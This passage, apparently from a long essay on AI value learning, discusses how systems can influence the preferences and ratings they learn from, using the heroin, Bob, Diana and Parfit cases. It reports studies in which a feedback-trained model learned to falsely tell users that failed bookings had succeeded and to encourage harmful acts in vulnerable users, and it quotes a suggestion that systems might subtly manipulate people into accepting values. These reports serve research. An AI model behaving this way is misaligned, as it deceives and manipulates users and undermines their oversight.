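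The counterfactual version rules out some of the evidence for the exception. If the default is a world in which nobody switched the system on, this person never receives the injection and never asks for more heroin. But their behaviour in that world fits any values they might have after an injection, so it wouldn't change the system's initial beliefs about injections. The system might also have medical records showing that people often seek heroin desperately after a first dose. If it assumes that these people are rational, it will infer the exception from the records without injecting anybody.

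Designers could instead choose a default in which someone asks the person beforehand whether they would like a secret injection. Almost everyone would say no, and the system could not change that answer. This is probably the most useful form of the remedy for such cases, but it still requires the system to make an assumption about the planner, namely that people answer such questions correctly.

More generally, designers have to supply the rule that connects facts about the world to reward functions. A rule based on the mother's answer, the father's answer or the result of a coin toss last year satisfies the definition of uninfluenceable learning. So does a rule that people want whatever they would ask for after a heroin injection, because how someone would react to heroin is a fact about them before the injection. All these rules prevent the system from steering what it learns, but only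 some would lead it to learn what people want.

### What systems learn from users' feedback

Many systems in use learn from clicks, views and ratings that they can affect. In this, they resemble the agent whose reward function someone will write in an hour. A simple simulation shows how far these signals can diverge from what people want, even when the system doesn't change anyone's preferences.

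*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) models a recommender that picks one of 1,000 videos each day and gets a reward of 1 if the user watches it to the end. Each video is a distance Δ_R from what the user enjoys and a distance Δ_p from the tricks that work on them, such as cliffhangers. The user finishes a video with probability exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²), but its value to them is 10 − 100Δ_R², where 0 is the value of whatever else they could have been doing.

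Suppose one video has Δ_R² = 0.05 and Δ_p² = 0.5. The user would gain 5 from it but has only a 58 percent chance of finishing it. Another video has Δ_R² = 0.2 and uses exactly the right tricks. The user would lose 10 from it but has an 82 percent chance of finishing it, so the recommender will choose it even though it makes them worse off.

In a simulation with 150 users, a recommender that knew both their preferences and their weaknesses got them to finish about 77 percent of its videos, but their average reward was about −2.4. A recommender that always chose the video they would enjoy most got them to finish only about 46 percent, but their average reward was about 3. A learner that treated finishing a video as proof of preference would wrongly conclude that the first recommender served users better. A third recommender, which initially knew only the users' preferences, made better choices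 for them at first and worse ones as it learned their weaknesses. The sizes of these effects come from the formulas that Gorman and Armstrong chose.

Language models can learn to influence the ratings they are trained on. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on feedback from users simulated by other language models, which rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, retrained the model on them and repeated the process.

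Within a few rounds, the model learned harmful ways to raise its ratings. In one setting, its ticket-booking tool always failed and users couldn't see the failure. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage drinking, theft or violence if the user would reward it.

The researchers then made only 2 percent of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful encouragement could win their approval. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged harmful behaviour in them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. An average over all users would barely show the problem, and the trained models often did no worse than before on standard tests of flattery and toxicity.

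Adding ordinary safety data reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often worked better. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the trained model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

These experiments used small models from 2024, and none of the feedback came from real people. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the settings were also partly artificial. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in deployed products.

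Williams and colleagues call the behaviour *feedback gaming*, because the model exploits flaws in how users give ratings. They reserve *feedback tampering* for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in what users value, but note that either description could fit their own results mathematically. This is the same choice as that between a forced planner and a twisted reward. A user who thanks a chatbot for encouraging them to drink may be giving a flawed rating, or may now want the encouragement, and the rating alone is consistent with both.

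### What approval after influence can show

Two later studies examined how people rate conversations that may distort their judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for ones that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements or take over decisions that depended on their values. Two of the researchers worked at Anthropic. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations.

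To study approval, they applied the same classifiers to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion had an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings, for every kind of distortion.

The ratings differed when the conversation contained signs that the distortion had happened. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave above-average approval. Users gave much lower approval when they had apparently made moral judgements that weren't their own, or had apparently acted against their values, for instance by sending a message the chatbot had drafted and then feeling it wasn't really theirs.

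This fits the explanation that people mark a conversation down only after they notice that it has misled them. The evidence for that explanation is limited, though, because the classifiers often identified distorted actions and judgements by the user's regret, and people who express regret unsurprisingly give low ratings. The study also can't show how the same users would have rated a less distorting conversation. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings could partly reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others.

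*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) provides a more direct comparison. In its study, participants considered hypothetical scenarios and received either sycophantic replies, which flattered people or took their side, or non-sycophantic ones.

| Participants' rating | Without sycophancy, in the reference condition | Change with sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 3.47 | +2.08 |
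| Likelihood of repairing the situation | 5.15 | −1.34 |
| Quality of the reply | 4.87 | +0.63 |
| Likelihood of using the system again | 4.19 | +0.82 |
| Moral trust in the system | 4.43 | +0.59 |

The replies that most changed how people saw their own conduct also received better ratings for quality and moral trust. People who are convinced they were in the right will think well of a reply that agreed with them, so the ratings partly result from the influence they are supposed to evaluate.

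A person's approval after a system has influenced them shows that they now rate the conversation highly, and it may predict that they will come back. But a flattered user's thumbs-up does not show whether they would rather have had an honest reply, just as the woman's choice of bread, once the system has locked the pantry, does not show whether she would have preferred something else.

A system could still learn a good deal from such ratings if it could compare them with the user's other judgements. Users could say beforehand whether they want candour or agreement, or rate the conversation again after hearing the other side of the dispute. If these judgements agreed, they would be better evidence than the thumbs-up alone, but if they conflicted, designers would have to decide which one counts.

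## Which preferences count when the system changes them

A user may give a flattering reply a thumbs-up, then disapprove of it after thinking it over. Both judgements can be sincere if the user's preferences changed in between. We can also describe the heroin case as a change in preferences. Whether the injection was a violation then depends on which of the person's preferences count.

### One behaviour, three descriptions

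The heroin case can be described in three ways. The person may have a single preference, the twisted reward, which contains an exception. They may start out wanting enjoyment, and the injection then makes them want pleasure instead. Or they may want enjoyment throughout, and the injection overrides that preference by taking control of what they do. All three descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation.

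| Description | Injection, then heroin | No injection, then feast | Is the injection a violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One preference with an exception | 1 | 1/2 | No |
| Changed preference, judged by the earlier one | 0 | 1/2 | Yes |
| Changed preference, judged by the later one | 1 | 1/3 | No |
| Changed preference, each outcome judged by the preference held at the time | 1 | 1/2 | No |
| Overridden preference | 0 | 1/2 | Yes |

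Saying that the preference changed does not yet give a verdict, whereas the other two descriptions do, because each specifies whose judgement counts. The twisted reward gives the same numbers as a changed preference that judges only what happens while the person holds it, and the override gives the same numbers as a changed preference judged from before the injection.

Describing the injection as a change in preferences also preserves information that the twisted reward leaves out, namely that the person rates heroin at 0 before the injection and rates the missed feast at 1/3 after it. Anyone who instead writes the preference with an exception has decided that neither rating matters.

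Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that any rule for scoring a person's changing preferences can be rewritten this way as an equivalent fixed reward function. The proof includes the whole history in each state's description, gives a reward of 0 at every step but the last, and at the last step gives the value the rule assigns to the history. Someone therefore has to choose the rule before the fixed reward function can be constructed.

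### A reward function that the system can alter

Carroll and colleagues extend the standard model of step-by-step decisions, in which a system in state s takes an action a, moves to a new state s′ and collects a reward. They add *cognitive states*. A person's cognitive state θ includes anything about them that affects how they rate events, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′), and the system's actions can move the person from one θ to another.

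R_θ is defined as whatever a good learning method would infer from the person in cognitive state θ. The model therefore depends on the method's assumptions about the planner, and a change in θ may be a change in someone's biases rather than in what they want.

A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no plan is best by every reward function the person could come to have. In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Doing so turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, while leaving him alone returns him to his usual self. His ratings of each step are:

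| | System leaves Bob alone | System shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob once converted | −100 | 100 |

Present Bob wants the system never to show him such material, even if he later converts, but converted Bob wants it always to show it to him, so no plan is best for both.

Suppose the system scores each step by Bob's view at that step. Leaving him alone for n steps scores 10n. Showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 at the first step, because he still hates them then, and 100 at each later step, for a total of 100n − 200. Over two steps, leaving him alone scores higher, by 20 to 0. Over three steps, converting him scores higher, by 100 to 30, and over thirty steps it does so by 2,800 to 300. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases where a person can change once and cannot change back. If the average reward available after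 the change is higher than the best available before it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

A stronger objection from Bob would not reliably protect him. If he rated the first step at −1,000, conversion would still win from the thirteenth step on. He could raise his objection further for longer periods, but converted Bob could raise his ratings in reply, and this could continue indefinitely.

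The totals also assume that a unit of reward means the same to both versions of Bob. Dividing all of converted Bob's ratings by 100 leaves his preferences unchanged, but converting him then yields less total reward than leaving him alone, however long the system runs. The case for converting him depends on how we weigh one version's ratings against the other's, and we can't infer that from either version's choices. Carroll and colleagues take no position on whether such comparisons make sense.

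Scoring every step by Bob's initial view avoids the comparison. If the system starts before his conversion, it leaves him alone, but if it starts afterwards, it shows him conspiracy theories forever. If he somehow loses interest and asks it to stop, it will convert him again, because it still scores each step by his initial view. Asking him again from time to time may not help, because if the system keeps him converted, he will keep asking for more.

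### Eight notions of alignment

The paper compares eight rules for choosing whose judgement counts. Applied to three steps with Bob, who starts unconverted, they give these scores:

| Rule | Whose judgement counts | Never showing | Always showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Final reward | Bob at the end | 30 | 300 |
| Initial reward | Bob at the start | 30 | −300 |
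| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have been at each step without the system | 30 | −300 |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob at each step, if the system leaves the course of his preferences unchanged | 30 | Forbidden |
| Myopic reward | Bob now, for the next step only | 10 | −100 |
| Privileged reward | A version of Bob that the designers pick, here the unconverted one | 30 | −300 |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version of Bob that could come about | Allowed | Forbidden |

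Under *real-time reward*, a system violates someone's preferences when it gives them less total satisfaction over time than it could have. This rule favours changing what people want, because satisfying new, easily satisfied wants adds to the total. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over the long term come close to following it.

Under *final reward*, something is a violation only if the person ends up minding it. The idea is that people judge better in hindsight, but this rule gives the system even more freedom to change preferences, because Bob's first objection no longer reduces the reward. Even if the system acts only once, converting him earns a reward of 100, compared with 10 for not converting him. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this rule, since raters judge an answer after reading it and a persuasive answer can affect the rating.

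Under *initial reward*, anything the person would have rated lower at the outset is a violation. This can prevent people from growing. A therapy chatbot that follows a client's first-day wishes may keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that the client would otherwise have come to question. Initial reward can also push people away from where they started. For example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it. His assistant could motivate him, but once he lives as a poet, he hates it and rates each step at −10. According to his initial preferences, the assistant should keep him writing, however miserable he becomes.

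*Natural shifts reward* is meant to allow for growth by using the views the person would have developed without the system. It still fails in Derek's case because he would have stayed ambitious without the assistant, so the assistant still makes him a poet.

*Constrained real-time reward* adds up the views people hold at each step but forbids any plan that alters how those views develop. This protects both Bob and Derek. But the rule treats every influence on someone's preferences as a violation, so it also forbids a tutor from getting a student interested in history. In most of the paper's examples, the only plan it allows is to do nothing.

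*Myopic reward* ignores everything beyond the next step, so the system has no reason to change anyone for the sake of later reward. But some influence raises reward immediately. Clickbait gives a user more reward now and leaves them disillusioned with the recommendations later, and a myopic system will choose it. It will also keep feeding Bob if he is already converted. A longer horizon would take the later loss from clickbait into account, but it would also give the system a reason to convert Bob, so no single horizon is safe in both cases.

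*Privileged reward* measures violation by a reward function that the designers consider the right one, perhaps one that reflects what the person would want if they were better informed. If the designers choose well, the rule works for Bob. But which reward function to choose is the question at issue, and even a sensible choice can go wrong for Derek. If the designers privilege his ambition, he again ends up an unhappy poet.

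Finally, *unambiguous desirability* forbids any plan that some version of the person would rate below doing nothing. From the remaining plans, the system picks one for which no alternative would make one version better off without making another worse off. Carroll and colleagues proposed this rule themselves, and they note that its main drawback is giving every version a veto. For example, a tutor could not correct a pupil's prejudice if the prejudiced pupil would rather keep it.

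The rule can also permit too much. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie aims to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for. A system can frighten him about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. The old Charlie rates drinking one unit at −1 and drinking two at 0, so he approves. The frightened Charlie rates his day at −5, mostly because he is anxious, but he too would rather drink two units than one. The paper lists frightening him as the best plan under unambiguous desirability, though it marks the verdict as hard to assess. Charlie's anxiety does not count against the plan because it lowers the frightened Charlie's rating of both options equally, so it cancels out, as the value of a locked evening did in the woman's choice of supper. Neither version of Charlie objects to the plan, even though his rating of his day at the time falls from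 −1 to −5.

### The same numbers in another story

Most readers side with the unconverted Bob. Carroll and colleagues then give the same numbers to a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and a digital trainer can either leave her alone or nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates being left alone at 10 and being nudged at −100. Once she is energised, she rates being nudged at 100 and being left alone at −100. She then wants the trainer to nudge her even on days when she is tired and would resent it.

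Many people would now favor Diana's preferences as they are after the system changes them. Yet her case and Bob's have the same states, actions, effects and rewards, so a rule that uses only this formal structure must treat them the same way. If protecting Bob and nudging Diana are both right, each of the eight rules gets at least one of the cases wrong unless someone adjusts it to fit details outside the formal structure.

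Carroll and colleagues accept that adding the relevant facts to the model would tell the two cases apart, but they doubt that anyone could elicit all of them in practice. For example, Diana may have installed the trainer herself, exercise is good for her, and converted Bob believes things that are false. Even with these facts, someone has to decide that a false belief discredits Bob's new preference and that Diana's tiredness discredits her old one. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) likewise argues that satisfying the preferences people express does not show whether a system respected their agency or shaped what they want.

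### Parfit's addict and poet

The philosopher Derek Parfit had already discussed both problems in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), as questions about what is good for someone. Its appendix *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* considers the theory that the best life for a person is the one that best fulfils all their desires throughout that life. Parfit objects that this theory counts too many desires. On this theory, if I meet a sick stranger and hope they recover, their recovery would make my life go better even if I never hear of them again.

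Restricting the theory to desires about one's own life resolves the example of the stranger but leaves a harder case. Suppose someone injects you, early in life, with a highly addictive substance. It gives you no pleasure, but each day you strongly want another dose, and the same person supplies you for life. Over fifty years you have more than 18,000 strong desires and fulfil every one. If a life is better the more fulfilled desires it contains, the injection made your life much better, which Parfit thought plainly false.

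His remedy is to distinguish *local* desires, such as wanting today's dose, from *global* ones, which concern a whole life or a large part of it. A theory that adds up local desires favours the addiction, but one based on preferences between whole lives does not, because hardly anyone would prefer a life with daily doses to one without them, however reliable the supply.

Real-time reward adds up satisfaction in this way, so Parfit's case counts against it directly. The distinction also helps with the heroin case. If the injected person craves another dose but still wishes the injection had never happened, their global preference makes the injection a violation, and we don't need to appeal to the preferences they had before it.

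Global preferences are less helpful with Bob, because his conversion changes them too. Looking back, converted Bob may prefer his life as a conspiracy theorist to the one he would otherwise have had. Parfit's addict doesn't raise this problem, because the substance creates a craving but leaves the rest of the person's outlook intact. If a system changed the outlook as well, the person's global preferences before and after the change would conflict, and we would again have to choose between them.

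Meta-preferences, such as wishing not to want a drug, raise the same question. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions cannot directly rate a change from one cognitive state to another. Adding such ratings would let Bob object to the conversion itself as well as to the material, but once converted, he could also approve of the conversion directly.

Derek's story adapts the poet example from an earlier part of the book. In Parfit's version, a man wanted most to be a poet when he was young, and his desire did not depend on his continuing to have it. Now he no longer cares. Does the old desire still give him a reason to write poems? In *Past Desires and the Dead*, Luper attributes to Parfit the view that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about, and questions his case for it.

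If Parfit is right, initial reward is a poor standard for someone who has outgrown an ambition. But Bob's conversion would then be excusable as soon as it succeeded, because Bob no longer cares about the desire that the system frustrated. To protect him, we would have to say that past desires stop counting once a person loses them, unless the system caused the loss. That is another exception for the system's own interventions, although this one protects the person.

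### Judging how the change came about

Bob's and Diana's new preferences may differ more in how they arose than in their content. Ammann (2023) argued in *1. Premise one* that people's values really do change, and later in the same series of forum posts that some of these changes are legitimate and others are not. Legitimacy in this sense depends on how the values changed, not on whether the new values are good, which is hard to judge because the change also alters the standard used to judge them.

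The series compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he has missed something in it and listens for weeks until he hears it. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to instil that love. Finley watches whatever a recommender system offers, much of which is jazz. Ammann counts Daniel's change as legitimate and Elsa's as illegitimate, and leaves Finley's in between. The cases differ in how far the person directed the process and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

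This explains the usual verdicts on the earlier cases. Secretly injecting someone with heroin fails the test, whatever they think of heroin afterwards. The trainer's nudges to Diana pass if she chose the trainer and can switch it off. A feed that converts Bob against his stated wishes fails, even if he is grateful afterwards.

The test itself needs a baseline for how someone acts when they are directing their own life. Suppose Elsa's cult leaves its doors unlocked and nobody walks out. The members may love the life, or the cult may have broken their will. We can't tell which from the unlocked doors, so we still have to decide whether their preferences were changed or overridden. We could give most weight to what people say before the process begins, as with Ulysses, but Daniel could not have said in advance what he would come to love.

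Some good changes also cannot be reversed. One commenter compared them to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. Ammann accepted that requiring legitimacy will sometimes rule out changes that people would have welcomed, but judged this better than the risks of not requiring it. The account does not yet cover how to treat children, whose parents and teachers decide much of what they will value before they can direct the process themselves.

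A system can also wrong someone by preventing a change in their preferences. The workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. An assistant that recommends hobbies based only on George's existing interests may leave him content but never show him the hobby he would have loved. This doesn't harm any of his existing preferences, so the loss counts as neither frustration nor override.

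*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines moral judgements that shift over time and argues that a system trained on people's answers should follow some shifts and ignore others. If people have thought further and formed a clearer view, engineers can give their later answers more weight. If people have stopped considering all the information in front of them, their earlier answers may be the better guide. If the variation is random, engineers need training methods that tolerate noise. They have to know what caused a shift to choose among these remedies, and a list of answers rarely shows the cause.

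### How preferences would have drifted without the system

Another approach is to compare a person's preferences with how they would have developed without the system, which doesn't require judging the process that changed them. Carroll and colleagues call this baseline the *natural reward evolution*, which is the probability of each course the person's preferences could take if the system did nothing throughout. A system influences someone if it changes those probabilities. Natural shifts reward and constrained real-time reward both rely on this baseline.

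Natural drift can be harmful. Suppose that Bob's neighbours are conspiracy theorists, and that without the system he would have a probability p of having joined them by next month. The natural-shifts reward averages over the Bob who joined them and the Bob who did not, weighted by probability. Showing him conspiracy theories then scores 100p − 100(1 − p), while leaving him alone scores 10(1 − p) − 100p. Showing them scores higher when p exceeds 11/31, or about 35 percent. If p is 40 percent, the system shows Bob the material even though he would probably have resisted his neighbours, and it does so even if the real Bob has resisted them and detests the material.

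The baseline also requires someone to define what counts as doing nothing. This is easy for a robot that can stand still, but a recommender system has to show something. For the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues took ordinary news as the default, assuming that a site ranking posts by users' votes would show it. They describe the choice as somewhat arbitrary. A company could instead choose last year's version of its own feed as the default, and then that feed's effects on its users would count as natural.

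Once many people use such systems, it is also unclear what a world without them would be like. Bob's views depend on his neighbours' views, which other systems may have influenced. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers a whole population instead of one user, and studies how closely systems follow people's current preferences as norms change and spread through social networks. It quotes a 2026 proposal by Kanwal and Tran to treat alignment as the regulation of how AI systems influence the development of human preferences. A regulator could set a common default, which would at least take the choice away from each company, but it would then have to decide which directions of preference drift to tolerate.

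### Ignoring effects that run through preferences

Designers can try to remove the system's incentive to change what people want, instead of deciding what people should want. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by manipulating it. People's preferences and political beliefs are typical examples.

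An action can earn reward along several causal paths. A recommendation may please a user at once, and it may also change the user's tastes so that later recommendations please them more easily. The proposal is to count the first path and ignore the second. Designers choose a default action and estimate how the user's tastes would develop after it. They then score every other action as if the tastes had developed in that way. If Z stands for the delicate part, a for an action and ā for the default, the score is

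E[U(a, Z_ā)],

the expected total reward U when the system does a but Z takes the values it would have had after ā. No action can improve its score by changing Z, so the system has no incentive to try. The counterfactual form of uninfluenceable learning is a special case in which Z is the reward function.

A small simulation shows the effect. An agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10, while an agent whose score treats the person's position as delicate takes the long route and earns 1. The second agent does take the short route if the person ends up in the river for some other reason, including a random slip by the agent.

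Farquhar and colleagues regard this flexibility as desirable in many cases, but it is less attractive in Bob's. Suppose someone else converts him. The system now starts from his present view, under which showing him another conspiracy theory scores 100 and leaving him alone scores −100. It therefore shows him one and makes the same calculation at the next step. This keeps him converted, even though the system never had an incentive to do that.

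In a second experiment, simulated recommenders showed ten types of article to ten types of user, who became more interested in whatever they saw. Farquhar and colleagues treated the users' preferences as delicate and tried three baselines for them. One used the preferences that a trusted plan would have produced, another used a rule for how preferences normally develop, and the third froze preferences at their starting values. All three slowed the drift by similar amounts without noticeably reducing accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and the trusted plan, which gave the best of the three baselines, was itself a random choice of articles.

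Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to do harm. If the content that most interests a user also radicalises them, a recommender with no incentive to change their politics will still radicalise them. Farquhar and colleagues say that nobody knows how to prove stability for a given system. Over more than one step, experiments alone cannot identify these path-specific effects, so designers have to rely on a simulation or on further assumptions.

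In the heroin case, suppose that the injection works only by changing what the person wants, and that the designers treat those wants as delicate. The method then scores the injection as if the person still wanted what they would have wanted without it. That person would sit down to the feast, worth 1/2, so injecting and not injecting score the same. The system gains nothing by injecting, but it also loses nothing, so any small advantage elsewhere could determine whether it injects. The method removes one incentive for the violation but doesn't count it as a violation.

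Even this protection depends on how the designers describe the person. If they write the preference as a single twisted reward, heroin becomes valuable because an injection has taken place, which looks like an ordinary fact about the world rather than a change in what the person wants. Unless they mark that fact as delicate, the path through it stays open and the injection again scores 1 against 1/2. The designers have to decide whether to call the injection's effect an exception or a change in preference before the method can protect anyone.

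## Adding assumptions about what counts as a mistake

People make this kind of decision about each other every day. If someone asked for heroin after a secret injection, nearly everyone would blame the injection. Yet the impossibility results apply to human observers as much as to machines, since both can observe only behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that did not come from observation or a preference for simplicity. They call these *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A machine that is meant to reach the same verdicts needs such assumptions too, but how few would be enough is an open question.

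People only partly agree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and survey research in which the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values. Any division of someone's behaviour into wants and mistakes therefore partly reflects whoever made it. Whatever source of assumptions is proposed, two reasonable people might use it and reach different verdicts.

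### One assumption, applied to the injection

Suppose engineers adopt the single rule that what someone does after a secret injection is not evidence of what they want. The system then learns only from evenings without an injection, when the person sits down to the feast. If it also assumes that people choose sensibly on those evenings, it can discard the pleasure reward, which predicts heroin every time. Enjoyment and the twisted reward both remain, because they match on those evenings. But the twisted reward's exception no longer helps explain the evidence, so the system now penalizes it for complexity, as it did the idle bonus for locked evenings. The system therefore chooses enjoyment and leaves the person alone.

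A very improbable exception can still affect what a system does if the system is free to invent the new aim, as the example of humming over the feast showed. To exclude the exception, engineers need a rule about what people can want, rather than about evidence. They could stipulate that no outcome is worth more to a person after a secret injection than it would have been without one. The twisted reward breaks this rule because it raises the value of heroin from 0 to 1, but the rule allows a preference not to be coerced, which only lowers the value of outcomes that follow coercion.

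Both rules work for the case that inspired them but cause problems in others. Suppose a paramedic injects an unconscious diabetic with a hormone that raises blood sugar, and the patient wakes up and thanks the paramedic. The rule about evidence would discard the thanks. The rule about wants handles this case well, but engineers could not extend it to everything people do in secret, because many people enjoy a birthday cake more if their friends planned it secretly. So the engineers have to know already which interventions resemble the heroin injection.

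### Alice's poker hand

One way to avoid writing such lists is to look at what happens inside the person. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice playing poker against Bob. With the shared cards, her two kings make a full house. Of the 990 hands Bob could hold, only one would beat hers, a pair of tens that would give him four of a kind. But Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand and pays the winner.

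She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will almost certainly win. Or she may want Bob's affection, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his manner that he holds the tens. Either explanation would lead her to call, even though the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other in this hand.

We could learn whether Alice wants to win or lose by reading her algorithm, even though her move is the same in both cases. One possible program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, which would show that she wants to win. Another estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half, which would show that she wants to lose.

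This works only if the variables mean what their names suggest. Suppose the program that examines Bob's behaviour computes 0.1 and therefore calls. Alice is trying to lose if 0.1 is her chance of winning, but she is trying to win the money if it is Bob's chance, because she thinks he is bluffing. The code is the same in both cases, and the variables in a human brain have no names. Armstrong later suggested identifying an inner variable by the facts about the outside world that it predicts. He also warned that researchers could construct inner variables complicated enough to match almost anything.

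In practice we would probably watch Alice play other hands, such as one where she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would help with a human Alice, but only because we already assume a great deal about how people behave.

A brain scan could provide evidence about the injected person too. It might show that whatever usually represents the value of food still favours the feast while a separate process drives the search for heroin. That would be good evidence that the person had lost control. But the scan might instead show that the valuation itself had changed and now favoured heroin, which would support the exception. Inner evidence can therefore make twisted rewards more or less likely, rather than excluding them altogether, but only once someone has decided which kind of brain activity counts as wanting. People could reasonably disagree about that, and a philosopher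 who thinks wants depend only on how a person responds to situations would reject the whole method.

### Letting people say what their mistakes are

Designers could also let the person decide what counts as a mistake. In the forum post *Learning (meta-)preferences*, something is a bias only if the person regards it as one. The system starts with the preferences that someone's choices reveal and corrects them using the person's meta-preferences. For example, many people are prejudiced and would rather not be, so the system would discount the effect of prejudice on their choices.

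Meta-preferences can need correcting too. Someone may want their choices never to depend on options they turn down, but still think it right to take the second-largest piece of cake to avoid looking greedy. A higher-level preference then restores the choice that the general principle ruled out.

The post suggests learning all this from data that the system cannot influence, such as the person's behaviour over the past year. If the person spent that year wishing never to become an addict, the system would treat a craving after the injection as a bias. But the post lists addiction among its difficult cases, because addicts may say they want to remain addicts even if they would once have wanted never to start. The method therefore excludes the exception only for people who disown the craving, and the result depends heavily on which year the system learns from.

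In 2019 Armstrong developed these ideas into a research agenda for constructing one utility function from a person's many conflicting preferences. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Find the person's *partial preferences*. These are comparisons they make in their own thinking between situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. Each has a weight that reflects how strongly they hold it.
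2. Fill in the gaps with short hypothetical questions that leave the person in an ordinary state of mind. Ignore judgements formed under drugs or after brain surgery, since such methods can get people to endorse almost anything.
3. Group similar preferences, extend them to new situations and put them on a common scale.
4. Add them up by weight. Preferences about what kind of person to be may need a different formula, so that a large gain in one respect cannot make up for a loss in another.
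5. Use meta-preferences to raise or lower the weights, and let the person's views about the procedure change the procedure itself.
6. Check that the result does not recommend anything people would recognise as a disaster.

Step 2 settles the heroin case by excluding the request for heroin from the calculation. Without that step, the verdict would depend on the weights. Suppose the craving has a weight of 10 and the preference for the feast a weight of 4. If the person's wish to be free of cravings reduces the first weight by 80 percent, the feast outweighs heroin by 4 to 2. If it only halves the weight, heroin outweighs the feast by 5 to 4. The verdict therefore depends mainly on the filter for ordinary states of mind, and reasonable people would put its boundary in different places. It is unclear, for instance, whether someone who is frightened, exhausted or newly in love is in an ordinary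 state.

The filter also allows some exceptions. A person in an ordinary state of mind can have preferences about extraordinary states, so the preference of someone who sincerely says they would want a steady supply of heroin if they ever became addicted counts. This seems right, and Ulysses's instructions to his crew would count for the same reason.

One objection is that the agenda would lock in unexamined values. It corrects preferences that rest on factual errors, but a cruel person's utility function would still be cruel. Armstrong wants the result to be stable, and a commenter worried that it would become permanent before people had learned to reason well about values. The commenter also thought many people's meta-preferences were terrible. Armstrong replied that he would give more weight to those people's ordinary preferences, and that he was aiming for an adequate result rather than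 an ideal one. His reply adds another normative assumption about whose meta-preferences deserve less weight.

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's “Research Agenda v0.9”* objects to how much of the agenda's structure is built by hand. Image recognition researchers spent years designing features by hand, then got much better results from larger models with more computing power. The post suggests that value learning will probably follow a similar pattern. It also questions whether people are reliable guides to how a machine should reason about their values, because they often recommend principles that would be disastrous if carried out.

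A reader of that post proposed a simpler method. The system would find every plausible way to generalise from what a person has said, construct cases where these conflict, and ask the person about those cases. This would work well for the secret injection case, since almost everyone has a clear answer. The post's author replied that people give contradictory answers about unfamiliar situations and haven't had enough time to think them through.

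In the agenda, Armstrong expects people to reject any list of values that a machine presents as theirs, simply because a machine presented it. He suggests involving them in the process but, more troublingly, adds that if the utility function is safe enough, we might want the system to subtly manipulate them into accepting it. Judged by the function the system constructed, this manipulation would benefit them, which is the kind of conclusion the assumptions were supposed to prevent.

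### Building in biases, or learning them

Psychologists have described many common errors, and a system could start with a list of them. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that infers what a person wants together with their false beliefs and one bias, *hyperbolic discounting*. Someone with this bias divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures their impatience. If k is 1 and each step is a day, they prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which feels like only $55. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because these feel like about $3.44 and $3.23.

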